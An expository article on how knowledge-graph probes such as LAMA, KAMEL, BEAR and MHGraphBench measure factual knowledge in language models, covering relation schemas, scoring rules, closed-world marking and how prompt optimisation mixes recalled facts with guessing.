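# Knowledge-graph probes of language models and the limits of fixed relation schemas

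## Triples, relation schemas and what a probe counts

A knowledge-graph probe tests how many facts a language model knows. Testers sample facts from a database in which every fact has the same three-part form, turn each one into a question or a sentence with a gap, and check whether the model supplies the recorded answer. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the widely adopted approach. The score is the fraction of facts the model completes correctly, and computing it takes no human grader. The denominator of that fraction depends on the database and on which facts the testers took from it.

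### One person in Wikidata

A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Douglas Adams, place of birth, Cambridge). *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge base as a finite set of triples and treats "knowledge graph" as a synonym. The word "graph" fits because one can draw every subject and object as a point and every relation as a labelled arrow between points. An object can also be a plain value, such as a date or a height, which has no arrows leading out of it.

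A relation schema is the fixed list of relations that a graph allows. Safavi and Koutra (2021) explain in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* that people write most of these schemas by hand, and that a schema determines which types of entity and relation may appear and how they may combine. This makes precise queries possible, such as a search for everyone born in Cambridge who worked for the BBC, but the graph cannot include a fact that fits none of its relations.

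Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is the graph that matters most for probing. Volunteers write it, anyone may edit it, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Relations in Wikidata are called "properties", and each has a number beginning with P. An editor can add a statement at any time, but a new property has to be discussed first. Statements can also carry qualifiers, extra property–value pairs attached to the main triple. In *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) give the example of the actor George C. Scott, who was married to Colleen Dewhurst from 1960 to 1965. The triple names the spouse, and the qualifiers hold the years. They counted 1.62 billion statements on 1 January 2025, about 20% of them with qualifiers. The total overstates the graph's breadth, because almost a fifth of those statements use one property, "cites work", which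 links a publication to another that it cites. The "spouse" property accounts for about 831,000.

The entry for Douglas Adams, the author of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, shows what all this looks like for one person. Špaček (2024), in *App Wikidata Print*, reproduces the whole entry in codes, and EntityFacts' *Douglas Adams* gives some of the same statements in words. A few of them:

| Relation | Object | Qualifiers |
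|---|---|---|
| place of birth (P19) | Cambridge | none |
| educated at (P69) | Brentwood School | 1959 to 1970 |
| educated at (P69) | St John's College | 1971 to 1974, degree, subject |
| employer (P108) | BBC | none |
| employer (P108) | The Digital Village | from 1996 |
| height (P2048) | 1.96 m | none |
| cause of death (P509) | heart attack | none |

Many of the remaining lines are catalogue numbers that identify Adams in national libraries, film databases, and fan wikis about Monty Python and the Muppets.

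The entry omits many true facts about Adams. According to *Douglas Adams*, a biography on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, he was six feet tall by the age of twelve and liked to joke that his form-master would tell pupils to "Meet under Adams". *Adams, Douglas*, an archive entry from St John's College, Cambridge, records that his stepmother paid for him and his sister Susan to attend private schools, and that he had two half-siblings, Jane and James.

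These facts are absent for different reasons. Wikidata has a property for siblings, but Špaček's printout lists one sibling and the college archive names three, so any editor could add at least two missing statements. The height at twelve would also fit, as a second height statement with a date qualifier. There is no obvious property for the joke or for who paid the school fees.

Someone may have filled these gaps since the printout was made. Razniewski and colleagues refuse to name a real incomplete entry because whenever they did so in earlier papers, readers completed it.

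### Everyday concepts in ConceptNet

LAMA, one of the earliest and most widely used probes, draws mainly on two graphs, Wikidata and ConceptNet. Wikidata describes particular people, places and works, while ConceptNet connects ordinary words and phrases. ConceptNet began as a machine-readable version of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that asked the public to contribute sentences about the most basic things a person knows, such as "A net is used for catching fish." In triple form, such facts look like (car, UsedFor, driving) or (dog, HasA, tail).

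*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) fits everything in its graph, as far as possible, to 36 core relations. Some, such as RelatedTo, PartOf and AtLocation, could describe almost anything, while others, such as HasPrerequisite, CausesDesire and ObstructedBy, are about actions and motives. Of the graph's more than 21 million links, 18.1 million come from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, so crowd-sourced common sense makes up only a small part of the graph, though it gives the resource much of its character.

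The two graphs also differ in whether they separate meanings that share a name. Wikidata has one entry for Elvis Presley the singer and another for the album *Elvis Presley*. ConceptNet by default has a single node for "lead", covering both the metal and the verb.

### From a triple to a score

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of words and pieces of words. After "Douglas Adams was born in", a model might give "Cambridge" a probability of 0.4, "London" 0.3 and "1952" 0.1, with the rest spread over the other entries (these numbers are invented). Training shifts the probabilities towards the words that occur in the training text. Since that text contains many sentences about people's birthplaces, a model can learn facts without being shown a graph.

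Models differ in which text they can use for the prediction. Masked models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, learn by filling gaps: training hides some words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Models that continue a text, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predict each next word from the words before it:

probability of word *n*, given words 1 to *n* − 1

The probe "Adams studied at ___ from 1971 to 1974" suits a masked model, which can use the dates after the gap. For a model that continues text, the tester has to move the gap to the end or ask a question instead.

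A sentence with a gap of this sort is a cloze prompt. Nobody writes thousands of them by hand. Testers write one template per relation, for example "[subject] was born in [object]", and a program inserts the subject of each triple and leaves the object blank. The model then ranks its vocabulary by how probable each entry is as a filler. The usual score is precision at one, or P@1:

P@1 = prompts on which the top-ranked answer is the recorded object ÷ all prompts

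Some studies are more lenient and give credit if the recorded object appears anywhere in the top *k* predictions, such as the top ten. LAMA uses only prompts whose answers are one vocabulary entry long. This rule would exclude "St John's College" but probably not "Cambridge".

Adams's two "educated at" statements have different objects and dates, but a template that uses only the subject turns both into the same prompt, "Douglas Adams was educated at ___". The model has one top answer, so if each prompt has a single accepted answer, it must get at least one of the two wrong, even if it has learned both facts. The sample entry for Marie Curie in Razniewski and colleagues' survey lists eight people she advised, so the best possible P@1 on those eight prompts would be one in eight. Testers can avoid this by accepting any recorded object or by leaving out relations with several objects, but either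 choice changes what the score means.

### Answers that the graph does not record

How a tester should mark an answer that is not in the graph depends on how they interpret its absence. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement missing from the database is false. This is sensible for a company's personnel records, where someone who is not on the list does not work there. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown. The printout of Adams's entry has no line for a half-brother called James, so under this assumption Adams may or may not have had one.

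Razniewski and colleagues note that most large graphs built from the web operate under the open-world assumption, because nobody expects them to be complete. Probes generally mark answers under the closed-world assumption instead. P@1, for example, counts any answer the graph does not record as wrong. A model that completed "Douglas Adams's sibling is ___" with "James" would get no credit from a probe built on that printout.

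Closed-world scoring is understandable, because a tester who strictly applied the open-world assumption could mark answers right but never wrong. It does little harm for some relations. A person has only one place of birth, so if the graph correctly records Cambridge, "London" is wrong. It causes problems for relations that can have several true objects, because the graph may record only some of them.

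### Coverage and the choice of denominator

The quantity that people usually want from a probe is coverage:

coverage = true facts in a stated domain that the model knows ÷ all true facts in that domain

Razniewski and colleagues define the completeness of a graph in the same way, with a hypothetical ideal graph as the denominator. They call this ratio "recall" and note that the literature also uses "completeness" and "coverage" for it, not very consistently. They add that the ideal graph only makes sense where one could in principle draw up the full list, as with the member states of the United Nations. Hobbies don't meet this condition. Albert Einstein played the violin, but going for walks and eating chocolate might also count as hobbies, so there is no fact about how many he had and therefore no denominator. The problem is more severe for "everything about the world".

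A probe gets round this by supplying a denominator of its own, and the designers settle it in three decisions.

A probe's designers choose which graph to use. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, Wikidata has 1.62 billion statements and DBpedia, which programs extract mainly from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, has 75 million, so this choice alone can change the number of possible questions by a factor of more than twenty. The designers also choose the relations, which in a template-based probe are the ones for which somebody has written a template. They then sample facts and filter them, for example by answer length. The score is the share of the remaining facts that the model completes.

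Suppose a short biography of Adams contains twenty separate facts, Wikidata records eight of them, and four remain after relation selection and filtering. A model completes three of the four, so its P@1 is 0.75. If the prompts are a fair test of those four facts, the model encodes at least three of the twenty and lacks at least one, so its coverage of the biography could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. A large random sample of a graph's triples supports an estimate for the whole graph, because the untested triples resemble the tested ones, but not for facts outside the graph, because the sample was not drawn from them.

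Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, call this an availability bias, because a benchmark of predefined questions can evaluate only the knowledge that its designers chose to ask about. They stress that a model may know a great deal that the questions don't cover, and that a high score does not imply broad knowledge. P@1 is still a reasonable measure of what it counts. If a domain can be listed in full and the graph does so, the probe's denominator is the same as the one in the definition of coverage, and only the prompts remain a concern.

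Four problems make it hard to use these probes to measure how much of the world a model knows. The graphs that probes use lean towards encyclopedic facts, such as those in an article about a named person or place. They lack many true facts that their own relations could express. Their lists of relations leave out whole kinds of knowledge. And a model's score on the same facts can change with the wording of the prompt.

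## Benchmark scores: from LAMA to its successors

LAMA, short for "LAnguage Model Analysis", is the probe that most later ones copy or try to fix. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wanted to know whether a language model could replace the usual way of building a knowledge graph from text, which takes several programs, labelled training data and a schema. They count a model as knowing (Dante, born in, Florence) if it can fill the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___".

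### How LAMA turns facts into a score

LAMA's facts come from four sources. T-REx, a dataset that links Wikidata triples to Wikipedia sentences stating them, supplies 34,039 facts in 41 relations, with at most 1,000 per relation. ConceptNet contributes 11,458 facts in 16 relations. Google-RE adds 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died, and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, adds 305 questions.

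LAMA uses one handwritten template for each relation in T-REx and Google-RE. ConceptNet needs no templates because volunteers wrote sentences containing both the subject and the object, and LAMA blanks out the object. LAMA turns SQuAD questions into statements, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" becomes "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

The test limited each answer to one vocabulary entry because longer answers require extra settings, such as how to compare a three-word answer with a one-word answer, and Petroni and colleagues did not want those settings to affect the score. Vocabulary size can also affect the score, because the correct answer is harder to rank first in a longer list. ELMo, one of the older models in the test, chooses among about 800,000 entries and BERT among about 30,000. All the models therefore ranked only the 21,000 or so entries that their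 vocabularies had in common.

When a relation has several true objects, the testers removed the other valid objects in their data before ranking. For example, if the data list both Poland and Denmark as neighbours of Germany and the prompt is testing Poland, a model that puts Denmark first and Poland second is still marked correct. This solves the problem of Douglas Adams's two schools, but only for objects recorded in the data. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) uses the same German example but describes LAMA as marking "Denmark" wrong, which suggests that some later users of LAMA dropped the removal step.

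The overall score is the average of each relation's P@1, so a relation with 100 facts counts as much as one with 1,000.

### One composer's birthplace

For the prompt "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the recorded answer is Florence. BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models tested, ranked Rome first, Florence second and Naples third. Petroni and colleagues report log probabilities of −1.8, −1.8 and −1.9, or roughly 17%, 17% and 15%. Rome's lead over Florence disappears in the rounding, yet the item scores zero, the same as if Florence had ranked last of 21,000 candidates. It would have scored one if the correct answer earned credit anywhere in the top ten.

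BERT-large narrowed Conti's birthplace down to a handful of Italian cities, either from partial knowledge or by a sensible guess from an Italian name. P@1 gives no credit for this, which is fair if the aim is to test whether the model can name the correct city.

BERT-large lost the point on other items in the same random selection because of word forms. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", it put "dogs" first, while the recorded answer is "dog". For the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it chose "Labour" over "Labor", the party's own spelling. For Pope Clement VII's position, it ranked "Pope" above the recorded "pope", though "cardinal" ranked above both. Some items were too easy, such as the prompt for the location of the London Jazz Festival, which contains the answer.

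### The T-REx results

The models in the 2019 test are now out of date, so their scores matter mainly for what they show about the probe. Petroni and colleagues compared each model with a strategy that gives a relation's most common answers whatever the subject. They took those answers from the test data, so the baseline is the highest score this kind of guessing could get.

| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Commonest answers, P@1 | BERT-large, P@1 |
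|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-to-one (capital of) | 2 | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| all | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |

The overall score of 32.3% combines very different results. BERT-large did well on two relations where guessing is nearly useless, but on the 16 many-to-many relations it was only about two points ahead of the baseline. That small lead doesn't prove that BERT-large was guessing on those relations, because it and the baseline could have got different items right, and a controlled experiment is needed to distinguish knowledge from guessing.

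The paper's title compares models to knowledge bases, and its results give the comparison some support. Petroni and colleagues also tested a conventional program that extracts triples from text. They gave it the sentences that express the test facts and helped it match names to entities. It scored 33.8% on T-REx, barely ahead of BERT-large, which had no such help. BERT-large also had the recorded object in its top ten predictions about 60% of the time. These were surprisingly good results for a model that nobody had trained to store facts.

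"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" praises language models because they "require no schema engineering" and let users ask about an open class of relations. Its LAMA benchmark could hardly test this, because all but 305 of the 51,329 items, those from SQuAD, belong to a relation on a fixed list. This doesn't contradict the claim, since a model can answer questions that fit no schema even if testers need a schema to mark the answers. But the scores are evidence only about the listed relations. Later work mostly used T-REx alone, which narrowed the range further and dropped the SQuAD questions.

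### KAMEL: longer answers and more of them

Kalo and Fichtel (2022) designed *KAMEL* to test a wider range of Wikidata. Its test set has 46,800 queries, 200 for each of 234 relations. Each query consists of a subject and a relation, and the answer is the full set of recorded objects, up to ten. Answers can be several words long, and some are plain numbers (literals). The scoring accepts alternative names, so "USA" counts for "United States of America".

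The benchmark includes only facts matched to text in the English Wikipedia, so that a model had probably seen them in training. It leaves out relations that make little sense without qualifiers, such as "ranking", and quantities that need a unit, such as mass.

KAMEL is for models that continue a text. To show the model the format, the prompt begins with up to ten solved examples of the same relation, such as a question about which languages Barack Obama speaks followed by "English;Indonesian". The test question comes last. P@1 does not suit a list of answers, so Kalo and Fichtel use the F1 score, which combines two fractions:

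precision = correct answers given ÷ all answers given

recall = correct answers given ÷ all recorded answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, Wikidata records five languages for the actor Natalie Portman. A model lists four, three of which are in Wikidata's list, so precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%. The fourth answer would lower precision even if it were correct but missing from Wikidata, so this scoring is also closed-world.

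The best model, Meta's 13-billion-parameter OPT-13b, scored 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. When Kalo and Fichtel scored it on only the KAMEL queries whose relations also appear in LAMA, it reached 24.0%, so about four fifths of the drop occurred without any new relations. The two tests use different facts for the relations they share. LAMA's one-entry answers are common words, typically countries and big cities, while KAMEL's can be villages. For example, "shares border with" is easy for countries, but in KAMEL it mostly concerns small municipalities, and OPT-13b scored 0% on it.

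Some of KAMEL's results are less informative than they look. The highest-scoring relation was "animal breed", at 93%, because most of its animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds. Always giving the most common answer scores 9.7% over the whole test, more than half of OPT-13b's score. F1 was under 5% for queries with three or more answers, but the solved examples often showed only one answer each, so the model may have learned to stop after one. Birth years scored 0%. The predictions were plausible years, off by 59 years on average, but the scoring gives no credit for near misses.

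### BEAR: choosing between whole statements

KAMEL cannot test masked models such as BERT, and LAMA in its original form excludes many models that continue a text. Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to test both kinds in the same way. They also documented how many items the one-entry rule excludes for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that splits 88% of the names of United Nations members into several pieces. Using LAMA with RoBERTa means discarding 63% of the items in an average relation, and all of them for the relation "instrument".

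BEAR does away with the gap. For each fact, a program writes one complete statement per answer option, and the tester checks which statement the model finds most probable. For a model that continues a text, the score of a statement is

log-likelihood = sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it

For a masked model, the program hides the tokens of the statement one at a time, has the model predict each from the surrounding text, and adds up the log probabilities. When a word is split into several tokens, the program hides each one together with the later tokens of that word, because seeing those later tokens would make the hidden one easier to predict.

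Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Uganda. "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, compared with −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. Kampala scores highest, so the item counts as correct. Names no longer have to be a certain length to be eligible.

The designers of BEAR also balanced the answer options, so that each is correct equally often within a relation. Imbalance was a serious problem in T-REx, where the correct continent was Antarctica for 72% of the places, many of them obscure islands. With balanced options, always giving the same answer is no better than picking at random, which scores 4.7% on BEAR. The designers removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch, and favoured well-known subjects.

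These repairs made the list of relations shorter. To build BEAR, Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and dropped two thirds of them. They dropped some, such as "residence", because the answers change too often, and others, such as "made from material", because too many Wikidata entries were incomplete, so a true answer could count as an error. They also kept only relations with one correct answer per subject. The larger version of BEAR has 78 relations and 40,916 items, and the standard one has 60 relations and 7,731 items. This is sound test design and makes each mark more trustworthy, but it means that BEAR handles missing triples by avoiding the relations where they are common.

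Llama-2-13b, from 2023, scored highest of the 22 models in the original study, with 66.9%. BERT-large scored 19.9%. Masked and causal models face the same task, so they can also be compared at equal size. With 355 million parameters each, RoBERTa-large scored 21.5% and GPT-2 medium 19.0%. Wiland and colleagues treat the masked model's small lead as a hint that reading in both directions helps a model learn facts.

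### BEAR as a measuring tool

Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025), in *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, turned BEAR into a software package with a public leaderboard. The package can break a score down by subject area and run the probe repeatedly during a model's training. The overall score is accuracy over all items, so according to LM Pub Quiz, the project's website, relations with more items count for more, whereas LAMA gives every relation equal weight.

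One experiment by Ploner and colleagues shows how much the answer format affects scores. The smaller BERT model scored 31.3% on T-REx when it filled the gap from its whole vocabulary, and 40.5% when it chose between complete statements. They then trained it further on physics abstracts to see how much it would forget. After the first round, the gap-filling score had fallen to 24% of its starting value and the statement-ranking score to 72%. When prompted for Marie Curie's native language at the end of the training, the model predicted "considered", "discussed" and "presented", words that often follow "is" in scientific prose. Much of what looked like lost knowledge was a change in style, although the ranking score also dropped substantially. The ranking score could not have fallen to zero, because guessing gets some answers right.

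Researchers have since used BEAR to study more than accuracy. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) relates a model's recall of a fact to how often the fact occurs in the training text. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) test whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. If a model gives its chosen answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them should be right. Most models were overconfident, especially masked models. For the smaller BERT, confidence and accuracy differed by 45 percentage points on average. When Kissling and colleagues averaged over five wordings of each statement and counted only those that led to the same answer, the gap shrank to 22 points. For an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, it shrank from 19 points to 5.

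Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use BEAR to test methods that trace a model's output back to particular training examples. They count a fact as learned from part of the training text if a model trained on that part ranks the correct statement above every alternative and a model trained without it does not. They also found that their training corpus, a sample of public-domain and openly licensed text, supports only some of BEAR's facts. A low score can therefore mean that the answers were missing from a model's training text, even though BEAR's designers tried to pick widely known facts.

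### What "coverage" means in MHGraphBench

Many probes cover a single field. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023) counted 44 datasets for testing factual knowledge, including eight for special domains, six of them biomedical. A recent example of a single-field probe is *MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni et al., 2026), which is unusual in reporting scores under the name "coverage".

Liu and colleagues started from PrimeKG, a graph that links diseases, drugs, genes and other biomedical entities. They kept the triples that involve at least one of 42 psychiatric disorders and belong to one of seven relations, which left 4,621 triples and 1,847 entities. From these they generated nine kinds of multiple-choice questions. The easiest ask what type of thing an entity is, and GPT-5-mini got 98% of those right. Harder ones ask whether doctors use a drug for a disorder, should avoid it, or use it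 without official approval, with "none" as the fourth option. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.2, got 59% right.

To calculate coverage, Liu and colleagues first work out each model's accuracy on the questions involving a given entity or relation. They then average these accuracies in two ways:

average coverage = sum of the accuracies ÷ number of entities

degree-weighted coverage = sum of (accuracy × number of triples) ÷ sum of the numbers of triples

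The "degree" of an entity is the number of triples it appears in. The same two formulas apply to relations. The choice changes the order of the models:

| Model | Entities, average | Entities, weighted | Relations, average | Relations, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77.8% | 66.3% | 64.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 64.7% | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.8% | 62.4% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
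| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.5% | 50.9% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.2% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

GPT-5.1 is ahead of GPT-4.1 on the plain average of the relation scores but behind on the weighted average, because the two averages give the relations different weights. The relation linking diseases to proteins accounts for 3,565 of the 4,621 triples, so it makes up 77% of the weighted average but only a seventh of the plain one. Off-label use, with 54 triples, also makes up a seventh of the plain average but only about 1% of the weighted one. GPT-5.1 scores higher than GPT-4.1 on off-label use (71% against 63%) and slightly lower on proteins (61% against 63%).

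Among the entities, the 1,326 genes and proteins dominate the plain average. Many appear in only a few triples, so the question about their type can make up a good part of their score. The 75 diseases are only 4% of the entities, but every triple contains at least one, so they get just over half of the total weight when heavily connected entities count for more. Qwen2.5-32B is better than Mistral-7B at naming types and has the higher plain average, but Mistral-7B scores higher with this weighting.

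Both averages are valid. The plain average gives a rarely mentioned gene the same weight as schizophrenia, while the weighted average reflects what the graph's compilers considered important, since each fact they record about an entity adds to its weight. Someone choosing a model for questions about medication might want neither, because the protein links far outweigh the drug relations.

"Coverage" here also has a different meaning from the share of true facts that a model knows. Liu and colleagues' "triple coverage" averages three accuracies, for the subject, the relation and the object, so a triple can receive a high score without any question about that triple. Guessing raises the figures as well. Nearly all the questions on disease–protein links are yes-or-no checks, where a coin toss gets half of them right. GPT-5-mini got 65.9%. If it knew a share *k* of the answers and tossed a coin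 for the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2 = 0.659, so *k* ≈ 0.32

On that crude assumption, the model knew about a third of the answers, although its accuracy suggests two thirds. The "no" answers also depend on the graph being complete, because they were made by swapping an entity in a true triple and checking that the graph does not contain the result. Liu and colleagues warn that a claim missing from their graph may still be true, and no expert reviewed the questions. They describe the benchmark as a measure of agreement with a curated part of PrimeKG, which is more accurate than calling it "coverage".

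### One model, three scores

OPT-13b has taken LAMA, KAMEL and BEAR, so its results show what happens when the model stays the same and the probe changes.

| Probe | Relations | Scoring | OPT-13b | Without knowing the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (T-REx part) | 40 of 41 | F1, one answer | 52.9% | 22.0% (commonest answers, all 41) |
| KAMEL | 234 | F1, up to ten answers | 17.6% | 9.7% (commonest answer) |
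| BEAR | 60 | best of the listed options | 45.4% | 4.7% (random choice) |

Each of the three scores is OPT-13b's share of correct answers on a different list of facts, scored under different rules, so none of them is the share of the world's facts that the model knows. A longer list would not solve this by itself. KAMEL has nearly six times as many relations as LAMA, but its designers still chose which ones to include.

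Comparisons between models are more reliable, as long as the list and the rules stay the same. On BEAR, the OPT family's score rises from 16.4% at 125 million parameters to 47.9% at 30 billion, improving with each increase in size. That pattern is hard to explain unless the larger models know more of BEAR's facts. The scores do not show whether they also know more facts of other kinds. Wiland and colleagues note that BEAR does not test physical reasoning or the general properties of things, and that it probably still favours subjects prominent on Wikipedia.

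## Controlled experiments: wording and guessing

A controlled experiment keeps the model and the facts the same and changes one other thing, such as the wording of the prompt, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the model's knowledge. Researchers have used such experiments to test the claim, which dates back to LAMA, that a probe score is a lower bound on how many of the tested facts a model knows. The reasoning behind the claim is that a better prompt might bring out more of them.

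### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues accepted that other templates might work better than theirs. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues explain that a model may have learned a fact from sentences that look nothing like the template, so the template can fail where another wording would succeed.

Their example is DirectX, a set of programming tools from Microsoft. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first, with a probability of about 35%, and Microsoft second, with 11%. Given "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first. It also ranked Microsoft first given "DirectX is created by ___", but only just ahead of Intel. A tester who used only the first of these prompts would conclude that BERT had not learned who made DirectX.

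The argument is easier to check when the score is split into its parts, each as a share of the tested facts:

score = known facts − known facts that the prompt misses + unknown facts that the model guesses correctly

The score is a lower bound on how many facts the model knows, as long as correct guesses do not outnumber misses. The DirectX example illustrates misses. If guesses are rare, every prompt that raises the score brings it closer to the true count, so it makes sense to look for better prompts.

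### Searching for better prompts

Jiang and colleagues collected their prompts in an archive called LPAQA. They mined some from Wikipedia by finding sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple and keeping the words in between. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[subject] was born in [object]". This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where "capital" comes before both names, so for such sentences they used a grammatical parser to find the phrase that links the two. They produced other prompts by machine-translating a template into German and back. Some of the mined prompts were useless, such as a bare comma between subject and object.

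They tested the candidate prompts on a separate set of Wikidata triples and kept the most accurate one for each relation. This raised the T-REx score of BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, from 31.1% to 34.1%. A weighted combination of many prompts reached 39.6%.

AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, generates prompts that need not be natural language. It places a row of blank tokens after the subject and changes them one at a time, each time picking the vocabulary entry that it estimates will most increase the probability of the recorded objects in about 1,000 training triples. For country of citizenship, the result was "[subject] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___". Prompts like this one scored 42.2%.

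Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further and gave up on vocabulary entries as well. A language model converts each entry in a prompt into a vector, which in BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers. Their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts those numbers directly, so the finished prompt need not correspond to any words. For each relation *r*, it looks for the vectors that minimise

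L(*r*) = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log P(*o* | prompt for *r* with subject *s*)

The sum runs over the *N* training pairs of a subject *s* and its recorded object *o*. L is small when the model gives the recorded objects a high probability. Training changes only the prompt vectors, not BERT's parameters. The best version started from the vectors of LAMA's handwritten templates and scored 48.6%.

| Prompts for BERT-base | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All | Without helpful names |
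|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (always the commonest answer) | 1.8% | 23.9% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| LAMA, handwritten | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

If the score is a lower bound, at least 48.6% of these facts can be retrieved from BERT-base, and the handwritten templates missed more than a third of the retrievable ones. The one-to-one column doesn't fit this interpretation very well. It contains only two relations, "capital" and "capital of", and every optimised prompt did worse there than the handwritten one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work for capitals and that the search has trouble finding them. But capitals are also the only category where guessing the most common answer is nearly useless,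 so some of the gains elsewhere may have come from guessing.

### How much guessing can achieve

All three methods learn from triples that do not appear in the test. Zhong and colleagues found that these training triples can still contain information about the test answers, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born.

The simplest regularity is the class prior, which is how often each answer occurs for a relation, whatever the subject. In LAMA's native-language relation, the answer is French for 60% of the people. On the continent relation, a prompt that made BERT always answer "Antarctica" would score 72% without using any knowledge of particular places. Across all relations, always giving the most common object in the training triples scores 17.3%.

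Subjects' names contain further clues. Zhong and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that works from word counts. It estimates the probability of each object as

P(object | name) ∝ P(object) × P(word 1 | object) × P(word 2 | object) × …

where the words are those in the subject's name, and all the probabilities come from the training triples. For the relation "member of", it learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and it scored 59.6%, compared with 2.2% for the class prior. For "manufacturer" it learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and scored 62.0%. Its overall score was 24.6%. This program had read nothing except other triples, yet it came within seven points of BERT with the handwritten templates.

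To test whether optimised prompts actually exploit guessing, Zhong and colleagues ran the prompt searches on networks that had BERT's structure but did not encode the facts. They randomised all the parameters in one control and only the vectors that represent the vocabulary in the other. Any correct answer therefore had to come from the triples used to train the prompt. OptiPrompt found prompts that produced correct answers from both networks. AutoPrompt did so only with the randomised vocabulary and scored 0% on the fully random network. Most of the correct answers were the most common object for the relation, but some of OptiPrompt's were not.

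The same pattern appears with the real BERT. AutoPrompt's prompt for the relation "position held" was "[subject] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", and BERT completed it with "bishop" for every subject in the test. For the location of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, the recorded answer is "Europe". BERT answered "Europe" with LPAQA's prompt, "Antarctica" with the AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts, and "Wales" with the handwritten template, which is true but does not count as correct.

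Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into two groups to estimate how much of the improvement came from guessing. They called a fact "easy" if the Naive Bayes classifier or either of two randomised BERT networks, fully trained on the triples, could predict it, and "hard" otherwise.

| Prompts | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
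| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts, which can be predicted without a language model, and only two on hard ones. After weighting the groups by size, easy facts account for about five sixths of its improvement. OptiPrompt's nine-point gain on hard facts is better evidence that a good prompt can bring out knowledge the handwritten templates miss, although nearly two thirds of its improvement also came from easy facts.

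Neither label is enough to tell whether a model knew a particular fact or guessed it. BERT may well know that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne, even though the name contains the answer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a fact three simple programs failed to predict could still be predictable in some other way.

Handwritten templates are not trained, so they cannot pick up regularities from training triples, but BERT can still guess from names. Poerner and colleagues had already built a harder version of the benchmark, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), by deleting the questions whose subject makes the answer easy to guess, about a fifth of the T-REx facts. On the remaining questions, the handwritten templates' score fell from 31.1% to 21.8%, below the 23.8% that guessing the most common answers would score. BERT must have answered roughly two thirds of the deleted questions correctly.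 The drop shows how heavily the original score relied on questions where knowledge and guessing cannot be told apart. However, 21.8% is not a corrected estimate of what BERT knows, because it probably knew some of the deleted answers.

### What survives of the lower bound

The argument still holds for a single failure, such as BERT's wrong answer about DirectX. No single prompt could have shown that BERT lacked the fact.

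BERT-base's score of 48.6% does not establish that the model knows at least 48.6% of the facts, because the score does not show whether the known facts that the prompt missed outnumber the correct guesses. Optimising the prompt makes this problem worse, because the search rewards a correct guess as much as a recalled fact.

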